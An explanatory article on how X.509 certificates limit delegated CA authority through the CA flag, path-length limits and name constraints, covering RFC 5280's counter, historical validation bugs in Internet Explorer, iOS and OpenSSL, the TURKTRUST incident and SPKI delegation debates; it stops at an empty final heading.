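# Name constraints and path-length limits on delegated certificate authority

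## Certificate chains and why delegated authority needs limits

A digital certificate is a small signed file that ties a public key to a name. Whoever holds the matching private key can make digital signatures that anyone with the public key can check but not forge. Websites, mail programs and company networks use certificates to check whether a stranger's key belongs to the name the stranger gives. The organisations that sign certificates are called certificate authorities, or CAs. Nearly all CAs use the X.509 format, which the telecommunications standards body now known as ITU-T first published in 1988.

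A CA can also sign a certificate for another CA. The second CA can then sign certificates of its own, and software that trusts the first will accept them. Large CAs do this routinely. But one careless signature can let a stranger impersonate any website, so X.509 has fields that limit the power a CA passes on.

### What a browser checks

When a browser connects to www.example.com, the server sends a certificate. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, list the checks the browser makes before it shows the page. The name in the certificate must match the name in the address. The browser must recognise the certificate authority (CA) and know its public key, and the CA's signature must be valid. The certificate must be within its validity period, and the CA must not have revoked it. The server must also prove that it holds the certificate's private key, because the certificate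 is public and anyone can copy it.

Software that does this checking, such as a browser, mail program or code library, is called a verifier. The hard part is knowing the CA's public key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CA keys, and the Linux Foundation explains that the companies maintaining these lists have decided for the user which CAs to trust. A key on the list is called a trust anchor, or often a root. The list is short compared with the number of CAs that sign certificates for servers, so the verifier often encounters a signature from a CA that is not on the list. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), usually cited as RFC 5280, is the main rulebook for certificates on the internet. It describes how the verifier collects further certificates until they link the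 unknown CA to a trust anchor.

### One chain, link by link

The linked certificates form a chain, or certification path. Chuat, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust*, describe the typical web chain as three certificates long. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, issued many chains of that shape through a CA named R12, which it has since retired. With www.example.com standing in for a customer, such a chain looks like this:

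| Role | Subject (whom the certificate is about) | Issuer (who signed it) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | ISRG Root X1 | ISRG Root X1 |
| Intermediate | R12 | ISRG Root X1 |
| Leaf | www.example.com | R12 |

By signing the leaf certificate, R12 certifies only that the public key in it belongs to www.example.com. A fraudster who controls a domain can therefore get a valid certificate for that domain.

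By signing the intermediate certificate, ISRG Root X1 certifies that another key belongs to a CA named R12. The certificate also carries a flag that marks R12 as a CA, and RFC 5280 forbids verifiers from using R12's key to check other certificates if the flag is missing. The signature therefore confirms R12's identity and authorizes it to sign other certificates. ISRG Root X1 makes no claim about www.example.com, so the browser combines the root's claim about R12 with R12's claim about the site.

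The trust anchor, ISRG Root X1, signed its own certificate, which proves only that the signer held the private key matching the public key in the certificate. The browser trusts the anchor because that public key came with the browser's installation, which the user already relied on. Cooper and colleagues therefore leave the anchor's self-signed certificate out of the certification path, so they count what people call a three-certificate chain as a path of two certificates.

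The verifier works through the path from the top, starting with the anchor's name and public key, which it uses to check the first certificate. The issuer name must match, the signature must verify, the date must fall within the validity period, and the certificate must not be revoked. If these checks pass, the verifier takes the subject name and public key from that certificate and uses them to check the next one, and so on down to the leaf. It also records any limits it encounters along the way.

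Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and signs customers' certificates with intermediates. This limits the damage from a theft, because a CA can replace a stolen intermediate without waiting for every browser to change its list of anchors. It also tends to lengthen chains over time. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt generated two new roots and six new intermediates in September 2025. Browsers do not yet list the new roots, so the old roots signed them as well. The default chain now has four certificates for a site with an RSA key and five for a site with an ECDSA key, the newer of the two common types.

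### What an intermediate can do without limits

The checks along the path don't compare the name www.example.com with the name R12 or with anything else about R12. If R12's own certificate contains no limits, R12 can sign a certificate for a bank or a government ministry, and that certificate will pass every check. The browser has no information showing that R12 should not have issued it.

A CA can delegate its authority by mistake, as the Turkish CA TURKTRUST did in August 2011. SecurityWeek reported that TURKTRUST issued intermediate certificates to two organisations that should have received ordinary server certificates. One of those intermediates signed a certificate for *.google.com, which covers any host name directly under google.com. Google's Chrome browser detected and blocked that certificate on Christmas Eve 2012, and Google blocked the intermediate the next day, some sixteen months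 after the CA had issued it. Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors* quotes Google engineer Adam Langley as saying that intermediate certificates "carry the full authority of the CA" and that their holders can make a certificate for any website they wish to impersonate.

The industry tries to prevent this with rules for CAs. The PKI Consortium (2014), a trade body, explained that a publicly trusted CA may not issue an unconstrained intermediate for use in a security appliance, which sits on a company network and can generate certificates for the sites employees visit. Issuing one would break the requirement that someone who owns or controls a domain confirm each certificate for it. Domain owners can also publish a CAA record, a line in the domain name system that lists the CAs allowed to issue for their domain. CAs check these records but browsers do not,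 according to the Let's Encrypt glossary.

Such rules work well enough when the CA is careful and honest, but they offer little protection against a CA that is neither, or against a thief with a CA's key. The two organisations in the TURKTRUST case were never meant to be CAs. The holder of a private key can sign certificates alone, on a laptop with no network connection, and the parent CA gets no notice and no chance to object.

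The parent controls the text of the intermediate's certificate, so its signature covers any limit it writes there. The intermediate can't remove the limit without breaking the signature, and if it withholds the certificate, the verifier has no path to the trust anchor. The verifier is the right party to apply the limit because it is involved every time somebody relies on a certificate and acts on behalf of the person a false certificate would harm. This works only if the verifier reads the limit and enforces it.

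A parent CA can limit the authority it grants to another CA, but not the authority that CA gets from a different parent. Let's Encrypt advises thinking of a CA as "a key and a name", because several certificates can describe the same CA. Its retired intermediate E5 has two, one signed by ISRG Root X2 and the other by ISRG Root X1. If only one of them carried a limit, a server could send the other, and the verifier would never apply the limit.

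### Extensions and names

The limits are stored in the certificate as extensions, which are optional fields. Each extension has an identifier for its type, a value, and a yes-or-no marker for whether it is critical. The marker matters when the software reading the certificate is too old or too simple to support an extension. RFC 5280 requires a verifier to reject a certificate if it does not recognise a critical extension or cannot process its contents. The verifier may ignore a non-critical extension that it does not recognise, but it must process one that it does.

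Whether an extension is marked critical matters a great deal when it limits authority. Suppose a parent CA confines an intermediate to the names of one company, and an old mail program doesn't support that kind of limit. If the extension is non-critical, the program ignores it and accepts certificates the parent meant to rule out. If it is critical, the program rejects the whole chain, even when every certificate in it complies with the limit. Cooper and colleagues chose rejection, requiring CAs that follow their rules to mark name limits as critical. They also advise caution about critical extensions in general, since a certificate that much software rejects is of little use to its owner.

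Names can appear in two places in a certificate. The subject field holds a distinguished name, a series of attributes that usually runs from the general to the particular. For example, R12's distinguished name is country US, organisation Let's Encrypt, common name R12. The common name, or CN, is free text, and some older software accepted a website's host name there. Host names belong in an extension called the subject alternative name, or SAN, which lists the DNS names, IP addresses or email addresses that the certificate covers. The CA must verify every entry in the SAN. If software reads host names from both fields, a limit that covers only one can be bypassed by putting the name in the other.

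A certificate is self-issued when its issuer and subject have the same distinguished name. The trust anchor's self-signed certificate is one example. Another is the certificate a CA creates when it changes keys and uses the old key to sign a certificate for the new one. This gives no one new any authority, so RFC 5280 exempts self-issued certificates in the middle of a chain from its limits on both length and names. Because the exemption depends only on names, the certificate that ISRG Root X1 signed for the new Root YR counts as a level of delegation, even though one organisation runs both.

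### From a fixed hierarchy to limits in each certificate

Limits on CAs are older than the extensions that now express them. In the early 1990s the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, designed a secure email system called Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM). *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Kent, 1993, RFC 1422) defined its hierarchy. A single root, under the auspices of the Internet Society, would certify only "policy certification authorities", which would certify only CAs. Each policy certification authority published the standards it held CAs to. The CAs would certify users and could also certify further CAs.

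PEM also had a name subordination rule, which allowed a CA to issue certificates only for names beneath its own, so each CA in a chain had a narrower scope than the one above it. Kent used his own employer as an example. A CA named "US, Massachusetts, Cambridge, Bolt Beranek and Newman" could certify a Steve Kent in the company's Communications Division because his full name began with the CA's name. It could not have certified Paul Revere of 19 North Square, Boston, who appears in another of Kent's examples, because his name was in a different branch of the naming tree.

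Every PEM program had to check this rule itself and reject any certificate that broke it. For a revoked certificate, by contrast, a program only had to warn the user. The rule exempted certificates issued by the root and the policy authorities, so each program also had to know which CAs were policy authorities, and users had to approve each of those by hand. PEM fixed the top levels of the hierarchy but let a chain run through any number of CAs below a policy authority.

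PEM used version 1 of X.509, which had no extensions, so its designers had to build their restrictions into the hierarchy and the verifying software. Attempts to deploy PEM convinced people that the certificate format needed more fields. Version 3 added them, and the standards bodies completed its basic format in June 1996. Kent's RFC 1422 is now classified as Historic. Cooper and colleagues write that the new constraint extensions removed the need for name subordination. A CA could now have any name and any position in a hierarchy, and its certificate would specify its limits.

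The change made the system far more flexible, but it also reversed the default. PEM automatically confined every ordinary CA to its own branch of names. In version 3, name constraints are optional, and most parent CAs leave them out, which lets the CAs below them vouch for anyone.

X.509 is a very general standard, so the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote a profile specifying how to use it on the internet. The first version, RFC 2459, only outlined how to check a certificate chain. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Housley, Polk and colleagues, 2002) replaced it as RFC 3280 and gave a detailed algorithm so that different programs would produce the same result for the same chain. RFC 5280, which has the same title, replaced RFC 3280 in 2008. Programs may implement the check differently, provided their results match those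 of the published algorithm.

That algorithm checks two limits on delegated authority separately. The basic constraints extension sets how far a CA may pass its authority on, using the CA flag and an optional path-length limit. The name constraints extension sets which names the authority covers. If TURKTRUST's accidental intermediates had carried a path-length limit of zero, their holders could not have created further working CAs, but the *.google.com certificate would still have passed because it was a leaf. A name constraint confining each organisation to its own domain would have stopped it. So would a path-length limit of zero one level higher, on an intermediate that TURKTRUST used to issue the two accidental ones, because a verifier would then have refused to treat either of them as a CA.

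## The CA flag and the path-length limit

The basic constraints extension is among the smallest in X.509. RFC 5280 defines it as follows, in the notation the standard uses for all its data structures:

```
BasicConstraints ::= SEQUENCE {
    cA                 BOOLEAN DEFAULT FALSE,
    pathLenConstraint  INTEGER (0..MAX) OPTIONAL }
```

The first field is the CA flag. The second is the path-length limit, a whole number that the issuer may leave out.

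### What the two fields permit

The CA flag is off unless the issuer turns it on, and Cooper and colleagues treat a version 3 certificate without the extension as if the flag were off. A CA that forgets the extension therefore delegates no authority. But if the issuer leaves out the path-length limit, the new CA can appoint other CAs to any depth.

RFC 5280 requires CAs to put the basic constraints extension, marked critical, in every certificate whose key will verify other certificates. A second extension, key usage, lists what a key may be used for, which can include signing certificates. When key usage is present, the verifier must find the certificate-signing entry as well as the CA flag. A CA may include a path-length limit only in a certificate that has both the flag and that entry.

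The path-length limit is the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow a CA's certificate in a chain. The last certificate in the chain, which is usually a leaf but can be a CA certificate, does not count towards the limit. A CA with a limit of zero can therefore sign certificates for websites. It can also sign a certificate for another CA, and a verifier will accept that certificate when it is the last in the chain. However, verifiers will reject any chain that continues through it to a certificate that the second CA signed.

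### The counter

To apply the limit, the verifier keeps a single integer, which RFC 5280 calls max_path_length. It starts at n, the number of certificates in the path without the trust anchor. For each certificate except the last, the verifier then takes these steps in order:

1. Check that the CA flag is on.
2. Unless the certificate is self-issued, check that the counter is greater than zero and subtract one.
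3. If the certificate has a path-length limit smaller than the counter, lower the counter to that limit.
4. If the certificate has a key usage extension, check that it allows signing certificates.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the chain. Starting the counter at n imposes no limit at first, because only n − 1 certificates go through these steps. The counter can't reach zero unless some certificate's limit has lowered it.

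Let *m*ᵢ be the counter after certificate *i* and *p*ᵢ the limit in that certificate, with *p*ᵢ infinite if the issuer left it out. The counter starts at *m*₀ = *n*. For an ordinary certificate, the verifier requires *m*ᵢ₋₁ > 0 and sets *m*ᵢ = min(*m*ᵢ₋₁ − 1, *p*ᵢ). For a self-issued certificate, it sets *m*ᵢ = min(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *p*ᵢ) without requiring *m*ᵢ₋₁ > 0.

Suppose a trust anchor signs a certificate for a CA named A with a path-length limit of 1. A certifies B as a CA, and B signs a leaf certificate. In a second chain, B certifies another CA, C, and C signs the leaf certificate.

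| Chain | Certificate | Counter on arrival | After subtracting one | Own limit | Counter on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, leaf (n = 3) | A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| | leaf | 0 | last certificate, so no check | | chain passes |
| A, B, C, leaf (n = 4) | A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| | C | 0 | check fails | | chain rejected |

In the first chain, the counter runs 3, 2, 1, 0, and the verifier accepts the leaf because it doesn't apply the four steps to the last certificate. In the second, the counter is already 0 when the verifier reaches C, so validation fails. The test files for Mbed TLS, a library for small devices, include both cases. In the copy kept by Pigweed, a collection of software for embedded devices, an intermediate with a limit of 1 is followed by one more intermediate in a chain marked valid and by two more in a chain marked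 invalid.

B cannot get around this with a bigger number. A signs B's certificate, so A chooses the limit in it. Even if A writes 5, the verifier subtracts one from the counter on reaching B, leaving 0, then compares 0 with 5 and keeps the smaller number. If B writes 5 in C's certificate, the check on C fails before the verifier gets to that number. Because no certificate can raise the counter, a CA can never pass on more depth than it has left. The computer security term for this property is attenuation.

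The limit controls how many levels of CAs can follow a CA in a chain, not how many certificates that CA can issue. With a limit of 1, A may appoint one B or ten thousand of them, and each B may sign leaves for the whole web. The verifier checks one chain at a time and starts a fresh counter for each, so this check doesn't limit the number of Bs. The limit also doesn't reduce what a CA can do by itself, since a CA with a limit of zero can still sign a certificate for any bank. Designers of other delegation systems have disagreed about whether a number is the right way to limit the depth of delegation.

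A tight limit can also cause problems when a CA reorganises. Let's Encrypt's new RSA chain runs from ISRG Root X1 through Root YR and one more intermediate to the website. If ISRG Root X1 had given Root YR a limit of zero, the counter would reach 0 at Root YR, and browsers that trust only ISRG Root X1 would reject every site beneath Root YR. The limit on Root YR must be at least 1, and higher if Let's Encrypt adds another layer.

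### The exemption for self-issued certificates

The verifier skips the second step for self-issued certificates so that a CA can change keys. Suppose B has a limit of zero and uses its old key to sign a certificate for its new one. The path is B (old key), B (new key), leaf. The counter goes from 3 to 2 at the first B, then drops to 0 because of B's limit. The second B is self-issued, so the counter stays at 0 and the leaf passes. Without the exemption, the verifier would reject the second B.

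But the verifier recognises a self-issued certificate by its names and can't tell who holds the new key. B could let another organisation generate a key, then sign a certificate for that key under B's own name. That organisation would have all of B's power without changing the counter. Firefox's chain checker, mozilla::pkix, counted self-issued certificates in spite of the RFC. The developer briansmith reported the mismatch in *mozilla::pkix counts self-issued certificates in its enforcement of path length constraints*, and noted that the RFC's rule in effect lets an intermediate clone itself without involving the CA that issued it. Mozilla closed the report as invalid.

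The loophole gives B little that it lacked, since B could already hand over a copy of its private key or sign whatever the other organisation asked for. The advantage of a clone is that B can revoke the second key without losing its own. The path-length limit counts names in a chain, so a CA can share its power under one name whatever the limit is.

Self-issued certificates are exempt only from the subtraction. The verifier must still apply any limit written inside one, and software has got this wrong. In a 2018 thread on the OpenSSL mailing list, *Path Length Constraint ignored for Root and any self-issued certificate*, a user worked through the RFC's counter for a chain with a CA named EvilCA under a root with a path-length limit and concluded that OpenSSL should have rejected the chain. The user was right about self-issued certificates other than roots, but the RFC doesn't support the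 complaint about roots, because the anchor is not part of the path and verifiers may apply or ignore its limits.

BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, used in Chrome, Android and its own products, had the same fault. BoringSSL's *Fix handling of pathLenConstraint on self-issued intermediates* includes the test that exposed it. The test chain runs from the root through a CA with a limit of 1, a self-issued certificate for the same CA with a limit of 0, and another intermediate to a leaf. The counter should start at 4, fall to 3, then drop to 1 under the first limit and 0 under the second, so the last intermediate should fail. The old code skipped the second limit, which left the counter at 1 and let the chain pass. If a CA had tightened its own limit while changing keys, the new limit would have had no effect.

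### Software that never checked the flag

The path-length limit matters only if the verifier has checked the CA flag first, and for years Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, did not. *IE SSL Vulnerability* (Benham, 2002), posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq on August 5, 2002, described the fault. Mike Benham, better known as Moxie Marlinspike, had an ordinary certificate from the CA VeriSign for his own site, www.thoughtcrime.org. With that certificate's key he could sign a certificate for www.amazon.com, and Internet Explorer would accept the chain from VeriSign through his site to Amazon. All the signatures were genuine, but the browser never checked whether www.thoughtcrime.org was a CA.

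Internet Explorer 5 and 5.5 accepted any chain in which a customer's certificate had signed another certificate. Version 6 rejected the chain if the customer's certificate had a critical extension marking it as "not a CA", which Thawte usually included. VeriSign usually left the extension out, and the default in version 6 was to treat the omission as permission, so an attacker could still use a VeriSign certificate to issue others.

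Other programmers had understood the rule. Benham found that Netscape 4 and Mozilla, which both used the NSS library, were not vulnerable. In Mozilla's *Basic Constraints Tracking Bug*, a developer familiar with NSS recalled that the library had handled the rule correctly for years and that the team was shocked anyone could get it so wrong.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw but argued that it was hard to exploit. Microsoft's *Information about Reported Web Security Vulnerability* (2002) pointed out that an attacker would first have to divert the victim's traffic, that the attacker's own certificate would identify them to the police, and that a user could click the lock icon and inspect the chain. Benham's post had already answered most of this. An attacker could divert traffic with the usual techniques for hijacking connections and forge certificates as connections came in, and by the time a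 user thought to look, the attacker would already have the data. Benham's argument is stronger. Web certificates exist to protect people whose traffic someone has diverted, so the need to divert traffic first does little to make the flaw less serious.

In its security bulletin, Microsoft (2002) traced the flaw beyond the browser to CryptoAPI, a set of Windows functions that many programs used to check certificates. The functions ignored both the CA flag and the path-length limit. An attacker could therefore use a forged chain to sign an email as someone else or, in some networks, to log in as another user. Several Microsoft programs for the Macintosh had the same flaw, although they didn't use CryptoAPI. Commercial certificates for signing software were not affected, because they carried policy information that made Windows evaluate basic constraints correctly.

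Microsoft published a patch in early September 2002 and found within days that one of its own certificates failed the new check. Nobody had noticed the bad certificate earlier, when nothing enforced the rule. Microsoft used the certificate to identify hardware it had tested with Windows. Customers who installed the patch and then plugged in a new device could get a message that the device was untested, and some could not install it at all. Microsoft released a corrected patch on November 20.

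Nine years later Apple's iPhone software had the same fault. Trustwave's *iOS SSL Implementation Does Not Validate Certificate Chain* (2011) reported that iOS did not check basic constraints on the certificates in a chain, so the holder of any legitimate website certificate could sign certificates for any other site. The security firm Recurity Labs also found the flaw during a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Recurity Labs' *CVE-2011-0228 iOS certificate chain validation issue in handling of X.509 certificates* (2011) explained that an attacker could create a single universal certificate by using common names made only of wildcards, such as \*.\* and \*.\*.\*, and that the flaw exposed every application that relied on Apple's checking code, not just the Safari browser.

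Apple's *iOS 4.3.5 Software Update* credited both finders. The flaw affected iOS 3.0 through 4.3.4 on the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4. According to Trustwave's timeline, Apple patched the flaw ten days after its disclosure on July 15, 2011.

### Software that checked the flag and lost the answer

OpenSSL is an open-source library that a large share of servers and other programs use for encrypted connections. It did check the CA flag, but changes elsewhere in the code cancelled the check on two occasions.

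The first case was a flaw in how OpenSSL searched for alternative certificate chains. A server often sends certificates that could form more than one chain, and some of those chains may not reach a trust anchor. From versions 1.0.1n and 1.0.2b on, OpenSSL looked for an alternative chain when its first attempt failed. OpenSSL (2015) disclosed that an error in this logic let an attacker bypass certain checks on untrusted certificates, including the check of the CA flag, so a valid leaf could act as a CA, as in Internet Explorer. The flaw, CVE-2015-1793, affected four versions, and it affected servers as well as browsers because some servers ask their users for certificates. Adam Langley and David Benjamin of Google reported it on June 24, 2015, and OpenSSL released the BoringSSL project's fix on July 9.

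The second case, CVE-2021-3450, affected only programs that had turned on OpenSSL's optional strict mode, which applies additional security checks to each chain. Version 1.1.1h added a check that rejects certificates which spell out the parameters of an elliptic curve, the mathematical object behind some kinds of key, instead of naming a standard curve. According to OpenSSL (2021), the new check overwrote the result of the earlier check on the CA flag. If the curve was acceptable, the chain passed, even if a leaf had signed another certificate.

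Most programs were safe anyway, because OpenSSL normally checks the flag a second time when it confirms that a certificate suits its purpose, such as identifying a server. An attack worked only if the program had turned on strict mode and had either removed the purpose setting or never had one. BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, was not affected. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2021) explained that the bug entered OpenSSL after the fork, and that BoringSSL had rejected such curve parameters since December 2015.

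These two failures were harder to find than the earlier ones. Anyone who tried Benham's chain on Internet Explorer or an iPhone would have seen the problem at once. OpenSSL would have handled the same chain correctly in an ordinary configuration. To expose either failure, the tester also had to make the first chain fail or choose an unusual pair of settings.

Libraries have also rejected valid chains. An off-by-one error caused Mbed TLS to do so when the CA just above the leaf was an intermediate with a limit of zero, which is where a limit of zero makes most sense. *Fix bug checking pathlen on first intermediate* (Pégourié-Gonnard) removed the check at that point, since no intermediates can stand between a leaf and the CA that signed it. In *BasicConstraints pathLenConstraint validation*, a user of wolfSSL, another library common in small devices, reported that it refused a chain because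 the root and the intermediate below it both had a limit of 3. wolfSSL required each limit to be smaller than the one above. RFC 5280 has no such rule, since its counter takes whichever value is lower.

Errors like these don't let an attacker in, but they make CAs wary of using the limit at all. They are also more visible, because customers complain when they can't connect but see no sign of trouble when a program accepts a bad chain.

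The damage from accepting invalid chains depends on which field the software ignored. If it ignores the CA flag, anyone who can get a website certificate can act as a CA. If it ignores only the path-length limit, an attacker needs a CA certificate issued by a CA that had no authority to appoint another. Far fewer people can get one, and they have usually signed contracts. The BoringSSL fault was of this less serious kind, and it also required an unusual chain.

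### Testing libraries against each other

Testers can find such faults by giving a library certificates with odd combinations of extensions, but working out by hand what RFC 5280 requires for each one can take a long time. Chad Brubaker and colleagues avoided doing this for every certificate in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014) by giving the same certificate to several libraries and looking for disagreement. If one library accepts a chain and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a person can then work out which.

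Brubaker's team started with real certificates so that their test certificates would look plausible enough to pass the first checks. According to *Coverage-guided differential testing of TLS implementations based on syntax mutation*, a later paper on the same technique, the team collected 243,246 certificates from the internet and randomly changed the fields to produce test certificates. These "frankencerts", as the team named them, contained combinations of extensions that no competent CA would issue. The team generated about eight million and found 208 distinct disagreements among the libraries.

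One of the most serious findings was that two libraries, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL, could be made to treat a website's version 1 certificate as a CA certificate, so its owner could sign certificates for any domain. Version 1 is an old format without extensions, so its certificates can't carry the CA flag. RFC 5280 requires verifiers to reject such a certificate unless they confirm by some other means that it belongs to a CA. Internet Explorer had made the same mistake, but in these libraries it was limited to version 1 certificates.

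Most random changes are wasted because they produce certificates that every library rejects for the same reason. Later researchers tried to choose test certificates more carefully. The paper on coverage-guided testing describes one group that used statistical sampling to make its starting certificates more varied and another that built certificates from the rules in the RFCs.

*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of this approach, in which an AI agent proposes each change to a certificate. The software then constructs and signs the certificate and gives every library identical bytes. The agent uses the record of which libraries accepted it to plan the next change, so it can follow up on a promising result, which a random generator can't. The researchers tested 47 libraries in eight programming languages, covering X.509 and two other formats for proving identity.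 Their system found about twice as many distinct disagreements between libraries as the best earlier tool.

These included two severe flaws in wolfSSL, which its maintainers confirmed and patched within hours, and security bugs in a library behind a major web browser and in another that ships with major Linux distributions. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited wolfSSL's code without finding either flaw. The findings concern certificate and token checking in general, so they don't give a failure rate for basic constraints, but they strongly suggest that the checking code in mature libraries still needs work.

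Villa and colleagues sort disagreements by what an attacker would need to exploit them. An attacker can exploit a "vulnerability" without signing keys or a special position. A "security bug" violates the specification, but exploiting it requires something more, such as a particular configuration or a partly trusted party. A library that ignores path-length limits would normally fall in the second group, because the attacker must already be a CA. Their third category, "ambiguity", fits the old disagreement over limits in root certificates. RFC 5280 lets a verifier ignore a path-length limit in a trust anchor, so a library that does so is defensible, but a company that relied on that limit is still unprotected.

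The researchers acknowledge that their method can detect a mistake only when at least two libraries disagree. If every library had copied the same mistake, all of them would accept the bad chain and the test would record nothing.

### A CA that set the wrong flag

In 2011, the Turkish CA TURKTRUST mistakenly issued two certificates with the CA flag set. Browsers that accepted them were following the rules, so no browser test would have prevented the incident.

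TURKTRUST traced its security failure to an ordinary office mistake. A CA's software builds certificates from profiles, which are templates that list the extensions each product contains. Ozarar (2013) told other CAs and browser makers, in *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST*, that staff copied the profiles from the live system to a test system some time before June 2011. They then added two profiles with CA extensions to the test system, for testing, while the live system gained three new profiles for website certificates. Somebody later copied the test set back over the live one, which added the two test profiles to the live system and removed the three website profiles it needed.

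On August 8, 2011, the live system used the wrong profiles for two customers. Two days later, a request needed one of the missing profiles and the software raised an error. Staff replaced the whole set with the correct one. This fixed the problem, so nobody looked for its effects. TURKTRUST passed an external audit that November. Ozarar (2013) said in a separate statement, *Case Explanation by TURKTRUST*, that the company did not use intermediate CAs run by others for website certificates, so no one there had reason to expect any.

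One customer asked TURKTRUST to revoke its certificate before using it. The other certificate was for \*.EGO.GOV.TR, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in *Turktrust erroneously issued sub-CA certificates*. It served as an ordinary certificate on a web mail server for more than a year. On December 6, 2012, its owner moved it to a Check Point firewall set up to inspect encrypted traffic. The firewall automatically generated site certificates, now with a publicly trusted CA key, and produced the \*.google.com certificate the same day. Ozarar wrote that the available data strongly suggested no dishonest purpose, and the sequence of events makes that plausible.

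The error came to light only because a firewall happened to create a certificate in the name of Google, which also makes Chrome, the browser that caught it. TURKTRUST then identified the second mistaken intermediate, and Google blocked it too on December 26. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) adds that the company planned to stop giving TURKTRUST's customers the special status that browsers then displayed for certificates with extra identity checks.

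TURKTRUST responded with two new controls. One compared each finished certificate, including its basic constraints, with the policy for its type. The other restricted what a customer's certificate could contain at issuance. Rick Andrews, a participant in the same discussion, objected that the first control might miss a repeat of the original mistake. If a test profile with the CA flag reached the live system again, the finished certificate would match its profile and raise no alarm. Andrews suggested an alert whenever the system issued a CA certificate, which CAs do so rarely that staff could check every one. This control is better because it doesn't depend on the profile, which may itself be wrong.

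The incident also made people ask why TURKTRUST's own intermediate had no path-length limit. Gervase Markham of Mozilla raised the idea of recommending one for every intermediate that signs only leaf certificates. Sleevi (2013), a Google engineer, pointed out in the same thread that the limit had to be on TURKTRUST's intermediate. A limit of zero there brings the counter to 0 before the verifier checks the mistaken certificate, whereas a limit on the mistaken certificate itself takes effect only after that check. A limit is therefore most useful on a certificate that a CA issued deliberately and carefully, where it guards against a careless one further down the chain.

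Palmer (2013), also of Google, told the thread that Chrome already enforced path-length limits and that Google would be happy to require them if the community agreed. Sleevi did not consider software that ignored the limit a reason to leave it out, since such software would still accept the same chains. The limit would protect some users without making others worse off.

Existing intermediates were harder to fix. Issuing a new certificate with a path-length limit for the same name and key has no effect while the old one remains valid. Revoking the old one should solve this, but Sleevi warned that some programs build only one chain and fail if it contains the revoked certificate, without trying the replacement. Using a new name and key avoids that failure, but it protects only leaf certificates signed from then on, unless the CA also revokes the old intermediate, re-signs every customer's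 certificate and persuades each customer to reconfigure a server.

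## A number, a yes-or-no flag or no limit on onward delegation

X.509 limits the depth of delegation with a number. In the 1990s, another working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which was designing an alternative to X.509 called the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), also started with a number but later replaced it with a yes-or-no flag. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) records the arguments, and people who design delegation systems still have the same ones.

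An X.509 certificate ties a key to a name, so the program that reads it must still work out what the named person may do. An SPKI certificate ties a key directly to a permission, such as the right to read a particular file. The owner of the file keeps a short list of keys, which serves the same purpose as X.509's trust anchors. The holder of a listed key can sign a certificate that passes all or part of the permission to another key. The designers had to decide whether the holder of that second key could pass it on.

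### The three positions

Some members of the SPKI group wanted no control over onward delegation. A holder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key, or keep it and run a proxy service that signs whatever the intended delegate asks for. A ban stops neither, so these members thought it would achieve nothing and might teach people bad habits with their keys.

Others wanted a yes-or-no flag because some permissions should not be passed on any further. They imagined the US Commerce Department with a key that could declare encryption software exportable. The department might let manufacturers make that declaration themselves, but it would want a legal agreement with each one first, and the certificate would only record that the agreement existed. If manufacturers could pass the permission on, companies with no agreement could get it.

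Supporters of a number argued that it would slow the spread of a permission. The group chose the flag, although Ellison and colleagues admit that all three options still had supporters. A holder may use the permission either way, but may delegate all or part of it only if the flag is on. In X.509's terms, the flag is a path-length limit with two possible values, zero and unlimited.

The group dropped the number partly because nobody could predict the right one. A holder can always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. In another example from the same document, a firewall protecting military computers lists only the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission on. To set a number, the Secretary would have to know how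 many ranks lay in between, and any unit that added a layer would lock its own people out. A flag avoids this problem because each officer decides whether the next person may delegate further.

The group also considered letting someone delegate a permission without being able to use it, but dropped the idea because a delegator can always create a second key pair and delegate the permission to it.

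### Depth and width

The other objection to a numeric limit was that it doesn't restrict how many delegates each holder can appoint. If each holder appoints *b* others and delegation can go *d* levels deep, the number of people who receive the permission is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. With ten delegates per holder and two levels, that is 10 + 100 = 110 people.

| Levels allowed | Delegates per holder | Total delegates |
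|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 62 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The strictest limit in the table allows far more delegates than the loosest one, because the limit fixes only *d* and the holders choose *b*. This supports Ellison and colleagues' conclusion that depth is "not a tight control on proliferation".

A limit of zero controls width as well as depth. If the Commerce Department forbids all onward delegation, every manufacturer has to come to the department. If it allows even one more level, it no longer controls the width. The yes-or-no flag keeps zero, the only setting that controls both, which makes the group's choice look better than a compromise between two camps.

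The width objection doesn't rule out larger numbers entirely. A delegator may care less about how many people hold a permission than about how far down the chain they are. Someone who knows a contractor, and has some idea of how that contractor picks subcontractors, may want to allow at most two levels, a limit that a number can express but a flag can't.

### Proxy certificates

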